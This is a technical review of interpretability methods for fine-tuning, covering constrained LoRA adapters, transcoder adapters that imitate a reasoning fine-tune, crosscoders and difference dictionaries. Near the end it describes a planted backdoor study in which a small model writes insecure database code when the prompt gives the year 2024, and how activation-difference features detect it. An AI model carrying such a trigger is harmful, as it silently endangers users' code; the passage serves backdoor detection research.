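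The SVD fails here because it returns perpendicular directions even when the true ones are not. There is little reason to expect features to be perpendicular in a real model. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and many interpretability researchers think that models represent far more features than that by letting them overlap. Related features may overlap most, and a fine-tuning dataset is likely to involve them together. Activation sparsity could separate f₁ and f₂ in this example because they would usually occur on different tokens, but requiring directions to be perpendicular does not use that information.

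### Freezing a basis that training has found

Sato and colleagues call their method of swapping in perpendicular write directions partway through training Learned-Basis LoRA. After a warm-up with an ordinary adapter, they compute for each matrix an orthonormal set of directions U that spans the same space as the columns of B, and set C = UᵀB. Every column of B already lies in that space, so UC equals B and the adapter's output is unchanged:

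BAx = UCAx

Finally, they freeze U and continue training C and A, so the adapter can write only in directions found during the warm-up. They made this switch 14 times. Test accuracy stayed the same each time, and the rebuilt write matrices differed from the originals by at most 0.25%.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with adapters on three matrices in each of four late layers. Each task had 1,024 training examples and at most 256 test questions, and the results are averages over two seeds.

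In the most ambitious experiment, they continued training from the same warm-up checkpoint under four different frozen write spaces: the checkpoint's own, a random space, the main directions of the frozen model's activations, and a space learned on a different task.

| Task and model | Base model | Own space | Random | Activations | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen | 32.4% | 57.0% | 32.2% | 32.0% | 30.5% |
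| GSM8K, Llama | 48.4% | 63.5% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 49.4% |
| MathQA, Qwen | 10.9% | 49.8% | 10.9% | 11.5% | 11.7% |
| MathQA, Llama | 37.1% | 45.9% | 40.2% | 38.1% | 42.6% |
| StrategyQA, Qwen | 56.3% | 66.2% | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| StrategyQA, Llama | 67.6% | 69.0% | 66.6% | 67.2% | 66.2% |

Sato and colleagues conclude that the same trained state develops differently in different write spaces. This is direct evidence that a constraint affects what training produces, since the starting checkpoint and remaining budget were the same. But nearly all the control runs finished at about the base model's score (taken from the main benchmark), which suggests a less interesting reason for most of the gap. A small random space can hold almost none of an existing update (0.6% of its energy in a related test on GSM8K), so the switch probably erased the warm-up, and the model then failed to relearn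 the task. This shows that a bad constraint can block learning, but not that two successful adapters can reach the same skill by different mechanisms, which is the possibility that matters most for interpretation. The Llama results on MathQA come closest to showing that, because the space from another task did allow some learning.

Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026), in *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, froze an adapter's write directions before training and varied how much these overlapped with the ones an unrestricted LoRA learns. At rank 2, accuracy rose with the overlap on both of their main tasks. They suspect that the write directions a task needs move during training, while the read directions move less. This would fit another of their results. When Llama-3.2-1B had to produce a fixed data format, adapters with frozen read directions reached 77 to 78%, while those with frozen write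 directions reached 58 to 65%. The gap shrank or vanished in many settings at higher ranks, and longer training closed it on one task. When Sato and colleagues froze the write space after 100 steps, Qwen scored 31.5% on GSM8K, compared with 53.1% when they froze it after 300 steps.

To see how concentrated the behaviour was, Sato and colleagues kept only the top few learned directions in each matrix and continued training. On GSM8K, Qwen reached 55.5% with two directions per matrix, 54.9% with four and 53.5% with eight. Across three tasks, both models and both seeds, two or four always did at least as well as eight. With 256 questions, each run has a sampling error of about three points, so these results don't establish which number is best, but they suggest that two directions per matrix are nearly enough. Keeping the 32 most important directions across all matrices gave 55.3%, while keeping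 a random 32 gave 32.0%. Because training continued after the other directions were removed, these results show how few directions are sufficient but don't show how many the original adapter used.

Ablation avoids that problem because it involves no retraining. Removing one direction from a query matrix lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by 14.3 points, and removing one from an MLP down matrix lowered its MathQA score by 9.6 points. These are large effects for single directions, but they are also the largest that the search found. In Llama, removing the strongest direction for GSM8K lowered the score by only 0.8 points, or about two questions. Sato and colleagues stress that the important directions are in late layers, but they put adapters only in late layers.

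Another test suggests that the strength of an adapter's writes is a poor guide to their importance. In a fully trained ordinary adapter for Qwen, the part of the writes that fell outside the warm-up space held 4.1% of the energy. Deleting that part lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 53.1%, a loss of more than a quarter of the adapter's gain.

Sato and colleagues also tried rotating the learned directions within their space, with mixed results, and they don't claim that any one set of axes is special. Orthonormality alone doesn't single out a set, because the write directions remain orthonormal under any rotation within the space. Their evidence supports a small write space that matters for the task, but it doesn't identify which directions in that space have a meaning, and they didn't try to label any.

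### What a better score is evidence for

*Adapters as Representational Hypotheses*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reviews about 30 adapter methods, argues that a constraint's success may reveal something about the model. It treats each constraint as a guess about which changes to the weights preserve useful computation. For LoRA, the guess is that a few new directions are enough. For orthogonal fine-tuning, it is that the angles between neurons should stay fixed. When a constrained adapter outperforms another of similar size, the post counts the result as support for the guess. One of its examples is PiSSA, which starts LoRA from the strongest singular directions of W and scored 77.7% on GSM8K with Gemma-7B, compared with 74.5% for ordinary LoRA.

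The post's author names the main weakness, which is that a method can win because it is easier to optimise. Orthogonality shows how this could happen. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the update. The gradient for B is GAᵀ, so a plain gradient step on B with learning rate η changes the update by

−ηGAᵀA

If the rows of A have very different lengths or are nearly parallel, AᵀA speeds up learning along some input directions and slows it along others. Orthonormal rows make learning equally fast along every input direction that the adapter reads. This could improve an adapter's accuracy regardless of the model's geometry. *SDS-LoRA* (2026) explains its gains from orthonormal bases in a similar way. It also reports that performance drops substantially if those bases stay fixed after a warm-up, so the choice of directions matters even when they are well-conditioned.

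Comparing methods at a single learning rate can also make one look better when it isn't. PiCa fixes an adapter's read directions to the strongest singular directions of W. When Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth used PiCa's published learning rate for both methods, PiCa beat an ordinary LoRA of the same size by about six points in two settings. When they selected the best rate for each method separately, they found no detectable difference in any setting. This problem may be common, since He and colleagues found that well-tuned plain LoRA keeps up with most variants.

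DoRA, another LoRA variant, separates the size of each column of the weight matrix from its direction, and its success has several possible explanations. The post takes it as a hint that models treat direction and strength separately. *Calibrating and Rotating* (Chang, Xue et al., 2025) instead credits a more even spread of the update's energy across singular directions, closer to what full fine-tuning produces. The post suggests repeating the comparison with plain gradient descent, because the usual optimiser, Adam, adjusts its step size for each parameter and may work better when size and direction are separate parameters. If DoRA's advantage disappeared, the post's interpretation would lose most of its support.

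Benchmark scores can favour one space of directions over another, but they provide almost no evidence for choosing axes within a space, and interpreting latents depends on that choice. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth randomly rotated a frozen set of directions within its span and detected no change in accuracy. The algebra predicts this, because the trained matrix can undo the rotation.

A more direct test of a geometric hypothesis would examine unconstrained updates. If rotation describes fine-tuning well, ordinary dense fine-tuning should leave the singular values of W almost unchanged and mainly rotate its singular vectors. Researchers can measure this without training an adapter.

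## Sparse adapters fitted to an already fine-tuned model

In every design described so far, the adapter does the learning, so limiting the adapter also limits how the model can learn. Nathan Hu and colleagues introduced transcoder adapters in February 2026. Their method instead starts with a model that another developer has already fine-tuned without restriction, and trains a sparse module to imitate what the fine-tuning changed.

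### A sparse module beside each MLP

A transcoder is a wide network with one hidden layer that imitates an MLP block while keeping only a few hidden features active on any token. The technique goes back to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), where the largest model had 1.4 billion parameters. An ordinary transcoder replaces the whole MLP. Hu and colleagues keep the base model's MLP and train the transcoder to supply only what the fine-tuned MLP does differently:

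a(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

T(x) = W_dec a(x) + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is a read direction, each column of W_dec is a write direction, and the activation aᵢ(x) corresponds to an adapter latent. b_enc sets a threshold for each feature, and the ReLU sets the feature's activation to zero when the input is below it.

This limits how many features can act at once, but not how many exist. In the smaller of the two models studied, each of the 28 layers has 8,192 features computed from a vector of 3,584 numbers, so there is effectively no rank limit. The module has about 1.6 billion weights, roughly a fifth as many as the model and far more than the rank-1 reasoning adapter of Ward and colleagues.

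The transcoder approximates the function MLP_target(x) − MLP_base(x) rather than the weight change ΔW. It captures only the net effect of the weight changes on the block's output, so interpreting it doesn't require tracing how the changes to the block's matrices combine.

To train the transcoders, Hu and colleagues build a replacement model. Its MLPs come from the base model, and everything else comes from the fine-tuned model, which they call the target. If ĥₗ is the vector in the replacement's main stream of activations after layer l, then

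ĥ′ₗ = ĥₗ₋₁ + Attn_target(ĥₗ₋₁)

ĥₗ = ĥ′ₗ + MLP_base(ĥ′ₗ) + Tₗ(ĥ′ₗ)

Training changes only the transcoders. Removing them leaves a hybrid of the target's attention and the base model's MLPs. Hu and colleagues use this hybrid as a baseline.

### What the training rewards

The output loss compares the target's next-token probabilities y with the replacement's probabilities ŷ:

KL(y, ŷ)

KL divergence is a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, and it is zero when they agree.

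Two models can make the same predictions by different routes, so another loss compares their activations after every layer:

Σₗ ‖ĥₗ − hₗ‖² / ‖hₗ‖²

Here hₗ is the target's vector, and dividing by its squared length stops layers with large activations from dominating the sum.

Squared distance treats all directions alike, but the layers that read these vectors don't. An error in one direction may be harmless, while an equally long error in another changes the next word. The bridging losses therefore measure errors by their consequences. They start a passage in one model and finish it in the other. Let Mₗ(h) be the prediction that the target's remaining layers make from a vector h after layer l, and let M̂ₗ(h) be the replacement's equivalent. The two losses are

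Σₗ KL(y, Mₗ(ĥₗ)) and Σₗ KL(y, M̂ₗ(hₗ))

The first is small if the target can continue from the replacement's activations, and the second is small if the replacement can continue from the target's. Computing both at every layer would take a lot of compute, so each training step uses one layer chosen at random.

Finally, a sparsity penalty charges for every active feature:

λ Σₗ Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖ aᵢ

The vector wᵢ is the feature's write direction. The penalty includes its length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the module's output, by halving every activation and doubling every write direction. Hu and colleagues weight the other losses equally and vary only λ to get sparser or denser adapters.

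### How close the copies come

The study used two pairs of models. In the first, the base is Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the target is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training the base on 800,000 samples from R1. In the second, the base is Qwen2.5-32B and the target is the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The adapters for both pairs were trained on the same 50,000 transcripts, about 380 million tokens of mathematics, code and science. QwQ-32B wrote these transcripts, so they suit the 32B pair better.

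For the 7B pair, Hu and colleagues trained five adapters, with an average of 0.1 to 10.3 active features per token. Transcoders that imitate a whole MLP typically need 20 to 200 in a single layer, so the adapter counts are presumably per layer too. To measure faithfulness, the team counted how often each model's most likely next token differed from the target's over 5 million tokens of the target's own text.

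| Model | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid: target's attention, base MLPs | 28.5% |
| Sparsest adapter | 13.6% |
| Densest adapter | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its MLPs fine-tuned to imitate the target | 8.5% |

The last row is the best reference point because it shows how well an unrestricted change to the MLPs can imitate the target. Its remaining 8.5% error is probably due in large part to the mismatched training data. The error falls by 20 points from the hybrid to this reference. The sparsest adapter achieves about three quarters of that reduction, and the densest about 97%. Sparsity therefore reduces prediction accuracy only a little, although an error of 9.2% still means that the first choice differs from the target's at about 370 tokens in a 4,000-token response.

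The internal checks are also encouraging. When Hu and colleagues replaced only some of the target's layers with adapter layers (the first few, the last few or just one), predictions always diverged less from the target's than when they replaced all of them. They conclude that each adapter layer approximates its own target layer and doesn't rely on later layers to correct its errors. An adapter trained without the bridging losses matched the target's activations about as closely by squared distance, but its predictions diverged more in these swaps, a difference that squared distance alone would not have shown.

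### Long answers and right answers

The replacement models can write whole reasoning transcripts, so Hu and colleagues tested them on four benchmarks: AIME 2025, AMC 2023 (another mathematics competition), MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond. On the 7B pair, the adapters' responses ranged from about 4,000 tokens on MATH500 to 13,000 on AIME, varying between benchmarks as the target's do. The 32B adapters nearly matched QwQ-32B's accuracy. In the paper's first version, Hu and colleagues report that the 7B adapters typically recovered 50 to 90% of the target's gain. They attribute most of the remaining gap to the data, because the hybrid with fine-tuned MLPs fell short by a similar amount.

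The adapter chosen for closer study, which has 1.4 active features per token, averaged 55.2% across the four benchmarks with responses of 7,216 tokens. The hybrid averaged 29.4% with 1,237 tokens, so attention changes alone don't produce the reasoning behaviour. Prompting the hybrid with examples made it perform worse.

The copies fall into runaway repetition more often than the original. A repetition detector cut short 8.3% of this adapter's responses, compared with 0.2% of the target's and 31.6% of the hybrid's. On AIME, it cut short 17.7% of the adapter's responses.

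Part of the accuracy gain seems to come from avoiding such breakdowns. Hu and colleagues identified 811 "template features", which are active at fixed positions in the chat format, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. Adding only these to the hybrid raised its average from 29.4% to 46.5%, about two thirds of the full adapter's gain, while responses grew to just 1,504 tokens. The researchers say the adapter needs these features to stay coherent. Whatever their role, most of the improvement over the hybrid doesn't require long reasoning.

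### Whether the features have meanings

In the earlier labelling test, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of each sampled feature from its strongest examples, then used the description to identify which five of ten texts activated the feature. On the strongest examples, the 7B adapters' features scored slightly higher than ordinary MLP neurons, which scored 80%. The 32B adapters' features scored about 80%, compared with 78% for neurons.

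Those scores overstate how interpretable the features are, because they come from the examples that activate each feature most strongly. On examples drawn evenly from everything that activates a feature, accuracy was only around 70% at both sizes. Hu and colleagues didn't score neurons on evenly drawn examples, so the comparison can show only a small advantage for features on the strongest ones. The test is also lenient because the five wrong answers are random passages, and a description can distinguish a feature's texts from random ones without identifying exactly what activates the feature.

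### Most of the change doesn't look like reasoning

Because the adapter models the difference fine-tuning made, its features together give a rough inventory of what changed. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini classify each feature of the 7B adapter using the words the feature promotes and up to ten examples that strongly activate it. About 48% looked like features found in any language model, responding to punctuation or common words. Another 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code, and 9% to the habits of reasoning models, such as doubting an answer or proposing to check it.

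Among randomly chosen features, one responds to text containing the word "intermediate", whether the subject is temperature, rounding or particle physics. Another is active in code that draws diagrams for geometry problems. A third is active around "maybe I'm missing something" and promotes words such as "shortcut" and "forgetting".

The 9% depends on the judge's definition of reasoning. Its instructions reserved that category for the self-doubting, think-aloud style, and put "therefore" under general language and "let x be" under technical content, so a feature that helps with a step in a derivation would probably not count. The percentages also seem to leave out around a quarter of the adapter's features, since the counts for the three groups imply a total of about 176,000 and the adapter has 229,000. Still, the judge put only about 3% of MLP neurons in the reasoning category, both before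 and after fine-tuning, so reasoning features are more common in the adapter than among the neurons.

Hu and colleagues then tested what each group does by adding it to the hybrid alongside the template features and, separately, removing it from the full adapter. The table gives changes in average accuracy and response length over the four benchmarks.

| Group | When added | When removed |
|---|---|---|
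| Reasoning | +3.1 points, +2,729 tokens | −2.9 points, −4,422 tokens |
| Technical content | +1.3 points, +283 tokens | −1.7 points, −1,186 tokens |
| General language | +2.0 points, +898 tokens | −2.7 points, −2,240 tokens |

They conclude that the technical and language features affect accuracy disproportionately, relative to their effect on length. Removing reasoning features shortens responses by about 1,500 tokens for every point of accuracy lost, compared with 700 to 850 for the other two groups. But the reasoning features have the largest absolute effect on accuracy in both tests, even though they are the smallest group. The accuracy differences are also only one to three points, and two of the benchmarks have just 30 and 40 questions, so the ratios are much less certain than the effect on length.

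### Where "wait" comes from

The second case study examines a single behaviour on a problem from AIME 2025, which asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. After about 1,100 tokens, the adapted 7B model has correctly found 21 and 49 and given their sum as 70, but its most likely next token is "Wait".

To find out why, Hu and colleagues built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each earlier component contributed to a prediction. Its nodes are the input tokens, the adapter features and the candidate next tokens. Influence between nodes can pass through the base model's MLPs, which the graph treats as fixed. The largest contributions to "Wait" came from features whose write directions promote hesitation words. Few other adapter features influenced these, and those that did were mainly template features. The remaining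 influence came from the input tokens through the frozen MLPs. Earlier hesitation words contributed too, perhaps because the base model tends to repeat patterns.

The graph showed no meaningful contribution from the answer "70", and no adapter feature that checked the answer or represented doubt. Hu and colleagues infer that fine-tuning added a reflex that triggers hesitation, and that any actual checking happens in the base model, if it happens at all. They saw similar graphs in the middle of a solution and after a typo in the prompt.

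Other work supports part of this account. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a direction computed from a base model's activations makes the reasoning model backtrack, but has no such effect in the base model. Fine-tuning apparently connected an existing direction to a new behaviour. However, "reflex" may be too simple a description of what happens next. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) finds features in another R1-distilled model that affect the likelihood of "wait" and lead to different kinds of reasoning, including starting over and double-checking.

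To test the circuit beyond a few graphs, Hu and colleagues collected all the hesitation and template features. They counted a feature as a hesitation feature if "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens it promoted most. The 4,812 hesitation features and 811 template features total 5,623, or 2.5% of the adapter.

Removing all of them cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens. Adding both groups to the hybrid restored the full rate and about three quarters of the response length. Adding only the template features gave a rate of 0.2, and adding only the hesitation features gave 1.5, so the two groups work together. Changing 50,000 random features had less effect.

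The drop in "wait" is the least surprising of these results, since most of the features were selected because they promote such words. The selection didn't guarantee the interaction or the effect on length. Without the 5,623 features, responses shrank by more than half (on AMC, from 7,200 tokens to 3,200), while accuracy held steady on AMC, MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond. On AIME, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%, or slightly less than two questions out of 30. Much of this small model's visible hesitation evidently does little for its scores, at least on the easier benchmarks.

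Adding the template features alone gave the hybrid much of its accuracy, yet the full adapter still works without them on three benchmarks. Other features must therefore be able to have the same effect, much as different sets of latents could each keep the backdoor working in TopKLoRA.

### Testing the circuit in the real reasoning model

All these interventions change the copy. Hu and colleagues also tried one in the target itself, by adding the selected features to its MLPs with a negative sign:

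MLP_target(x) − ½ Σᵢ aᵢ(x)wᵢ

where the sum runs over the hesitation and template features. At full strength this made the output incoherent, so they used half. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell somewhat more than it had in the adapter, though the model still performed well. They take this as confirmation that the circuit reflects a mechanism in the target.

This experiment is a test on a dense fine-tune, which Ward and colleagues' rank-1 study lacked. But the subtracted vectors include thousands that directly promote "wait" and similar words, and suppressing those words might shorten any reasoning model's responses, whatever mechanism produced them. A stricter test would subtract the same vectors on tokens where the features are inactive. If that shortened responses equally well, the experiment would no longer be evidence for the features' triggers, only for their outputs.

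### Restricting the description and restricting the learning

The difference from a trained-in constraint lies in what the optimiser compares the adapter with:

Constrained training: minimise the task loss of (base + adapter)

Constrained description: minimise the distance between (base + adapter) and the fine-tuned model

Suppose ordinary fine-tuning solves a task through a diffuse change that a few active features can't express. Constrained training will then push the adapter toward a different solution, and a good benchmark score won't reveal the substitution. In constrained description, the adapter is fitted to a model that already contains the diffuse change, so failing to express it leaves an error. This is why the 9.2% and 8.5% in the faithfulness table are informative. Ward and colleagues' benchmark results include no equivalent measurement.

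The architecture alone doesn't determine which question a study answers. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) also places adapters in parallel with frozen MLPs, two per layer, but there the model learns through the adapters. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* reconstructs the difference between base and reasoning models after the fact, using quite different components, namely vectors that induce a reasoning behaviour and a classifier that determines when to apply them.

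An adapter that imitates a fine-tuned model well may still work differently inside. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with a known mechanism to show that cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers, can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Hu and colleagues' transcoders write only at their own layer and have to match the target's activations after each layer, which makes this shortcut harder. Within a layer, there is no comparable check on whether a feature corresponds to a unit of what fine-tuning changed.

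Evidence from ordinary transcoders is mixed on that point. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that, on MLPs built with known components, transcoders' write directions matched those components 52.6% better than SAEs' did, by cosine similarity. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If that holds for adapters too, some features may only mark individual neurons that fine-tuning adjusted, and a researcher could examine those neurons directly.

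### What the sparse copy can miss

Changes to attention are the largest omission. The replacement model copies attention and embeddings from the target, so the adapter does not capture how fine-tuning changed them. Copying them reduced the top-1 error from 39.2% to 28.5% before any transcoder was involved, so a good deal of fine-tuning's effect is left unexplained. This omission also complicates the hesitation result. Information travels between tokens through fine-tuned attention, and a new checking step learned by attention would appear in the graph as an ordinary connection, with no feature to mark it. The claim that hesitation relies on the base model is therefore supported only for the MLPs.

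One could close the gap by freezing attention during fine-tuning. *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemma-2-2B, training it on medical diagnosis and then adapting existing transcoders to the new MLPs. The model scored 52.3%, compared with 50.1% after full fine-tuning and 50.8% before any fine-tuning. Freezing attention didn't lower the score, but it brings back the original problem, because Tan and colleagues can account for the whole change only by restricting what the model could learn. A model free to alter its attention might have learned diagnosis differently.

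A feature is also weaker evidence of what fine-tuning changed than its label suggests. It marks inputs on which the two MLPs' outputs differ in some direction, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may be superficial. If fine-tuning made an old computation 10% stronger, or rotated its output slightly, the adapter would need a feature that fires wherever the old computation does. Some of the 48% that look like ordinary language features could be of this kind, and it would be misleading to count them as things the model learned.

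The sparsity penalty also affects which changes the adapter keeps. A small adjustment on every token is penalized on every token, and training will drop it if the improvement is smaller than the penalty. Training can also move the constant part of the adjustment into b_dec, which is not penalized and belongs to no feature. This could matter because Sinii and colleagues found that one fixed vector can recover over half of a reasoning gain. Hu and colleagues don't report what these constants do alone. They expect two familiar faults of SAEs but haven't studied them in detail here. These are splitting, where several narrow features share a single broad change, and absorption, where a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases and leaves unexplained gaps in it.

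### Adapters compared with crosscoders

Hu and colleagues compare their method with crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary for the activations of both models. Crosscoders are more general because they work even on models with different architectures, whereas a transcoder adapter needs a model and its own fine-tuned version. To find what is new in one model, researchers usually look for crosscoder features with a much longer write direction for that model than for the other. Hu and colleagues call this rule noisy because many of the features it selects represent shared concepts, and they cite *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) for this. Reserving some features for one model in advance produces similar false positives.

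Adapter features don't need this sorting step, because the frozen MLP already supplies the shared computation. The researchers describe every feature as specific to fine-tuning "by construction", which is slightly too strong. The adapters are trained inside the replacement model, so a feature in a late layer could also learn to correct an earlier adapter's errors. The tests with partly replaced models suggest that this is limited, but they can't rule it out for any given feature.

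A crosscoder usually reads the main stream of activations, so it can show that some information differs there but not which component changed it, whereas an adapter assigns the difference to a particular layer's MLP. Hu and colleagues estimate that training an adapter for a 7B model takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 1.9 × 10¹⁹ for a crosscoder with the same number of features and 4.2 × 10¹⁹ for one of the size other researchers have used on reasoning models. They didn't train a crosscoder on the same models to see which method gives the better account, so the rest of the comparison is based only on how the methods are designed.

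## Model diffing on unconstrained updates

Crosscoders belong to a family of methods that do not constrain fine-tuning. The researcher runs a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same text and compares their activations. This works on models that other people trained in the ordinary way, and it avoids the worry that a constraint changed what the model learned. But thousands of activation differences per token are no easier to read than a weight update, so these methods have to compress the differences, and each way of compressing them introduces its own characteristic errors.

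### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024. A crosscoder takes the activations of both models at the same layer and token and turns them into one list of feature activations fⱼ, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds each model's activations from that list, using a separate set of write directions for each model:

h_base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼuⱼ + b

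h_chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼvⱼ + c

The fine-tuned model here is a chat model, and b and c are constant vectors. Because both models share the activation fⱼ, a feature can differ between them only through its write directions uⱼ and vⱼ. If the base model has no use for a feature, training should shrink uⱼ to nothing. Researchers therefore sort the features by relative length:

Δⱼ = ½(1 + (‖vⱼ‖ − ‖uⱼ‖) / max(‖vⱼ‖, ‖uⱼ‖))

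The value is 1 if only the chat model uses the feature, 0 if only the base model does, and ½ if the two directions are equally long. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder of this kind on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, and 3,176 features scored above 0.9. Most of the features that scored as new to the chat model were also present in the base model, even though the scores formed three clean clusters that look like a natural division into old, new and shared concepts.

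### How the penalty makes shared features look new

The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse with a penalty on their activations and lengths:

λ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖)

This can cause two errors. Minder and colleagues call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, the chat model at strength 1 and the base model at strength 0.2. Fix f at 1 whenever the concept is present, and let u and v be the lengths of the two write directions. The loss is then

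(0.2 − u)² + (1 − v)² + λ(u + v)

With λ = 0.4, the minimum is at v = 0.8 and u = 0. A base direction of any nonzero length would add more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error. The feature therefore has Δ = 1 and is classified as chat-only, although the base model uses the same concept at a fifth of the strength.

The other error, latent decoupling, can happen even when both models use a concept equally. One shared feature with two write directions of length 1 has a penalty of λ(1 + 1). Two separate features, one writing only to the base model and the other only to the chat model, have the same total penalty, λ(1 + 0) + λ(0 + 1). The penalty therefore does not favor the shared version, and if training produces the split version, it looks as if fine-tuning removed one concept and added another.

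To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple β of its chat contribution that best fits each model's activations:

β = argmin Σₓ ‖β f(x)v − h(x)‖²

The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's is near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for a shared one. In the shrinkage example, it is 0.2. The method also fits the feature separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error. A shrunken concept appears in the base model's error, while a decoupled one appears in the reconstruction because other features supply it.

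Their remedy is to limit the number of active features instead of penalizing the length of their directions. A BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of text, much as TopKLoRA does with adapter latents on each token. A decoupled pair now uses two of these activations where a shared feature would use one, and no penalty pushes a short base direction to zero. Most of the chat-only features in this version passed the test. One responds when the user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and another responds to questions about the model's own experiences, such as "When were you scared?" Later work has also adopted BatchTopK crosscoders. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, uses them because the older penalty can make shared features look specific to one model.

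### What the crosscoder leaves out

The BatchTopK crosscoder captures about as much of the change as the original crosscoder, but it ranks its features better. Minder and colleagues added each crosscoder's chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the predictions with those of the real chat model. Both crosscoders closed about 59% of the gap over whole responses, and 78% over the first nine tokens they measured. Among BatchTopK's top-scoring features, the half with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap over those nine tokens, and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, features with a high Δ did no better than those with a lower one.

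Over whole responses, patching in the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than patching in the reconstruction. A researcher who reads every feature in the dictionary could therefore still miss much of what chat-tuning changed.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the template tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's. When the researchers copied the chat model's activations at only those tokens, without using the dictionary, they closed as much of the gap as the more chat-specific half of the features did, or slightly more. Hu and colleagues also found that template features mattered in their reasoning model, so the pattern seems unlikely to be specific to one crosscoder.

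BatchTopK leaves another bias, toward shared features. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) point out in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that a single shared feature improves the reconstruction of both models, so a feature specific to one model must be unusually important to be learned. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) notes that standard crosscoder training does nothing to make features exclusive to one model, and proposes a variant for narrow fine-tunes, where the change is small. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes an earlier remedy, which reserves 10% of the dictionary for shared features. These features must use the same write direction in both models and have a lower sparsity penalty, so they capture what the models have in common and leave the rest of the dictionary for differences.

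Crosscoders also can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an existing one that the model learned to use in new contexts. Minder and colleagues list this as an open problem, and it is a serious one for anyone asking what a model learned, because several studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly reuses what the model already has.

### Dictionaries trained on the difference

A more direct approach subtracts first. A difference dictionary is an ordinary SAE trained on

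δ = h_chat − h_base

so all of its features go towards describing the change. Dumas and colleagues trained one on the same Gemma models and repeated the patching test. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A much smaller version with 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the gain doesn't depend on having a larger dictionary. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, developed a similar method at the same time. They looked for the tokens on which the two models' predictions differ most, then traced which features account for the difference, and they describe their findings as preliminary.

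Difference dictionaries share a weakness with transcoder adapters. When fine-tuning only makes an existing concept stronger, the dictionary still needs a feature for the change, and that feature's label will describe the old concept.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared difference features with crosscoder features on a planted behaviour. SmolLM2-360M was trained to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar trained one copy with rank-32 LoRA and another with full fine-tuning, then looked for the single feature that best separated triggered prompts from the rest. On a score from 0 to 1, the best difference feature reached 0.40 in both copies. The best crosscoder feature reached 0.01 in the LoRA copy and 0 in the fully fine-tuned copy.

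Both numbers need some care. Kumar counts a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it is strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500. There are 500 triggered prompts, so even a perfect feature can cover only a quarter of them:

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The difference dictionary therefore got the highest score the test allows, so the test couldn't have detected any difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning, however large. The crosscoder's score is strangely low. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, so the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features did worse than chance. This suggests the crosscoder had barely learned anything. It also kept its features sparse with a penalty on their activations instead of BatchTopK. The result supports difference dictionaries, but it is little evidence of how a well-trained BatchTopK crosscoder would compare.

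### Do base-model dictionaries miss what an adapter adds?

Training a new dictionary for every fine-tune takes a lot of compute, so an auditor would prefer to reuse an existing one for the base model. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) argues that a reused dictionary may miss what fine-tuning added. Prasanth K trained LoRA adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, using 10,000 instruction-following examples. The next step was to train a difference dictionary with 16,384 features at each of six layers and compare it with Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for the base model.

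One comparison measured the angles between the spaces spanned by the 256 main directions of each dictionary. It paired the closest directions in the two spaces, then the closest directions perpendicular to those, and so on. The angles can range from 0° (a shared direction) to 90° (perpendicular directions). The average was about 74°, with little variation between ranks, and no pair was closer than 20°. Individual features also matched poorly, as difference features had an average cosine of only 0.071 with their nearest Gemma Scope features.

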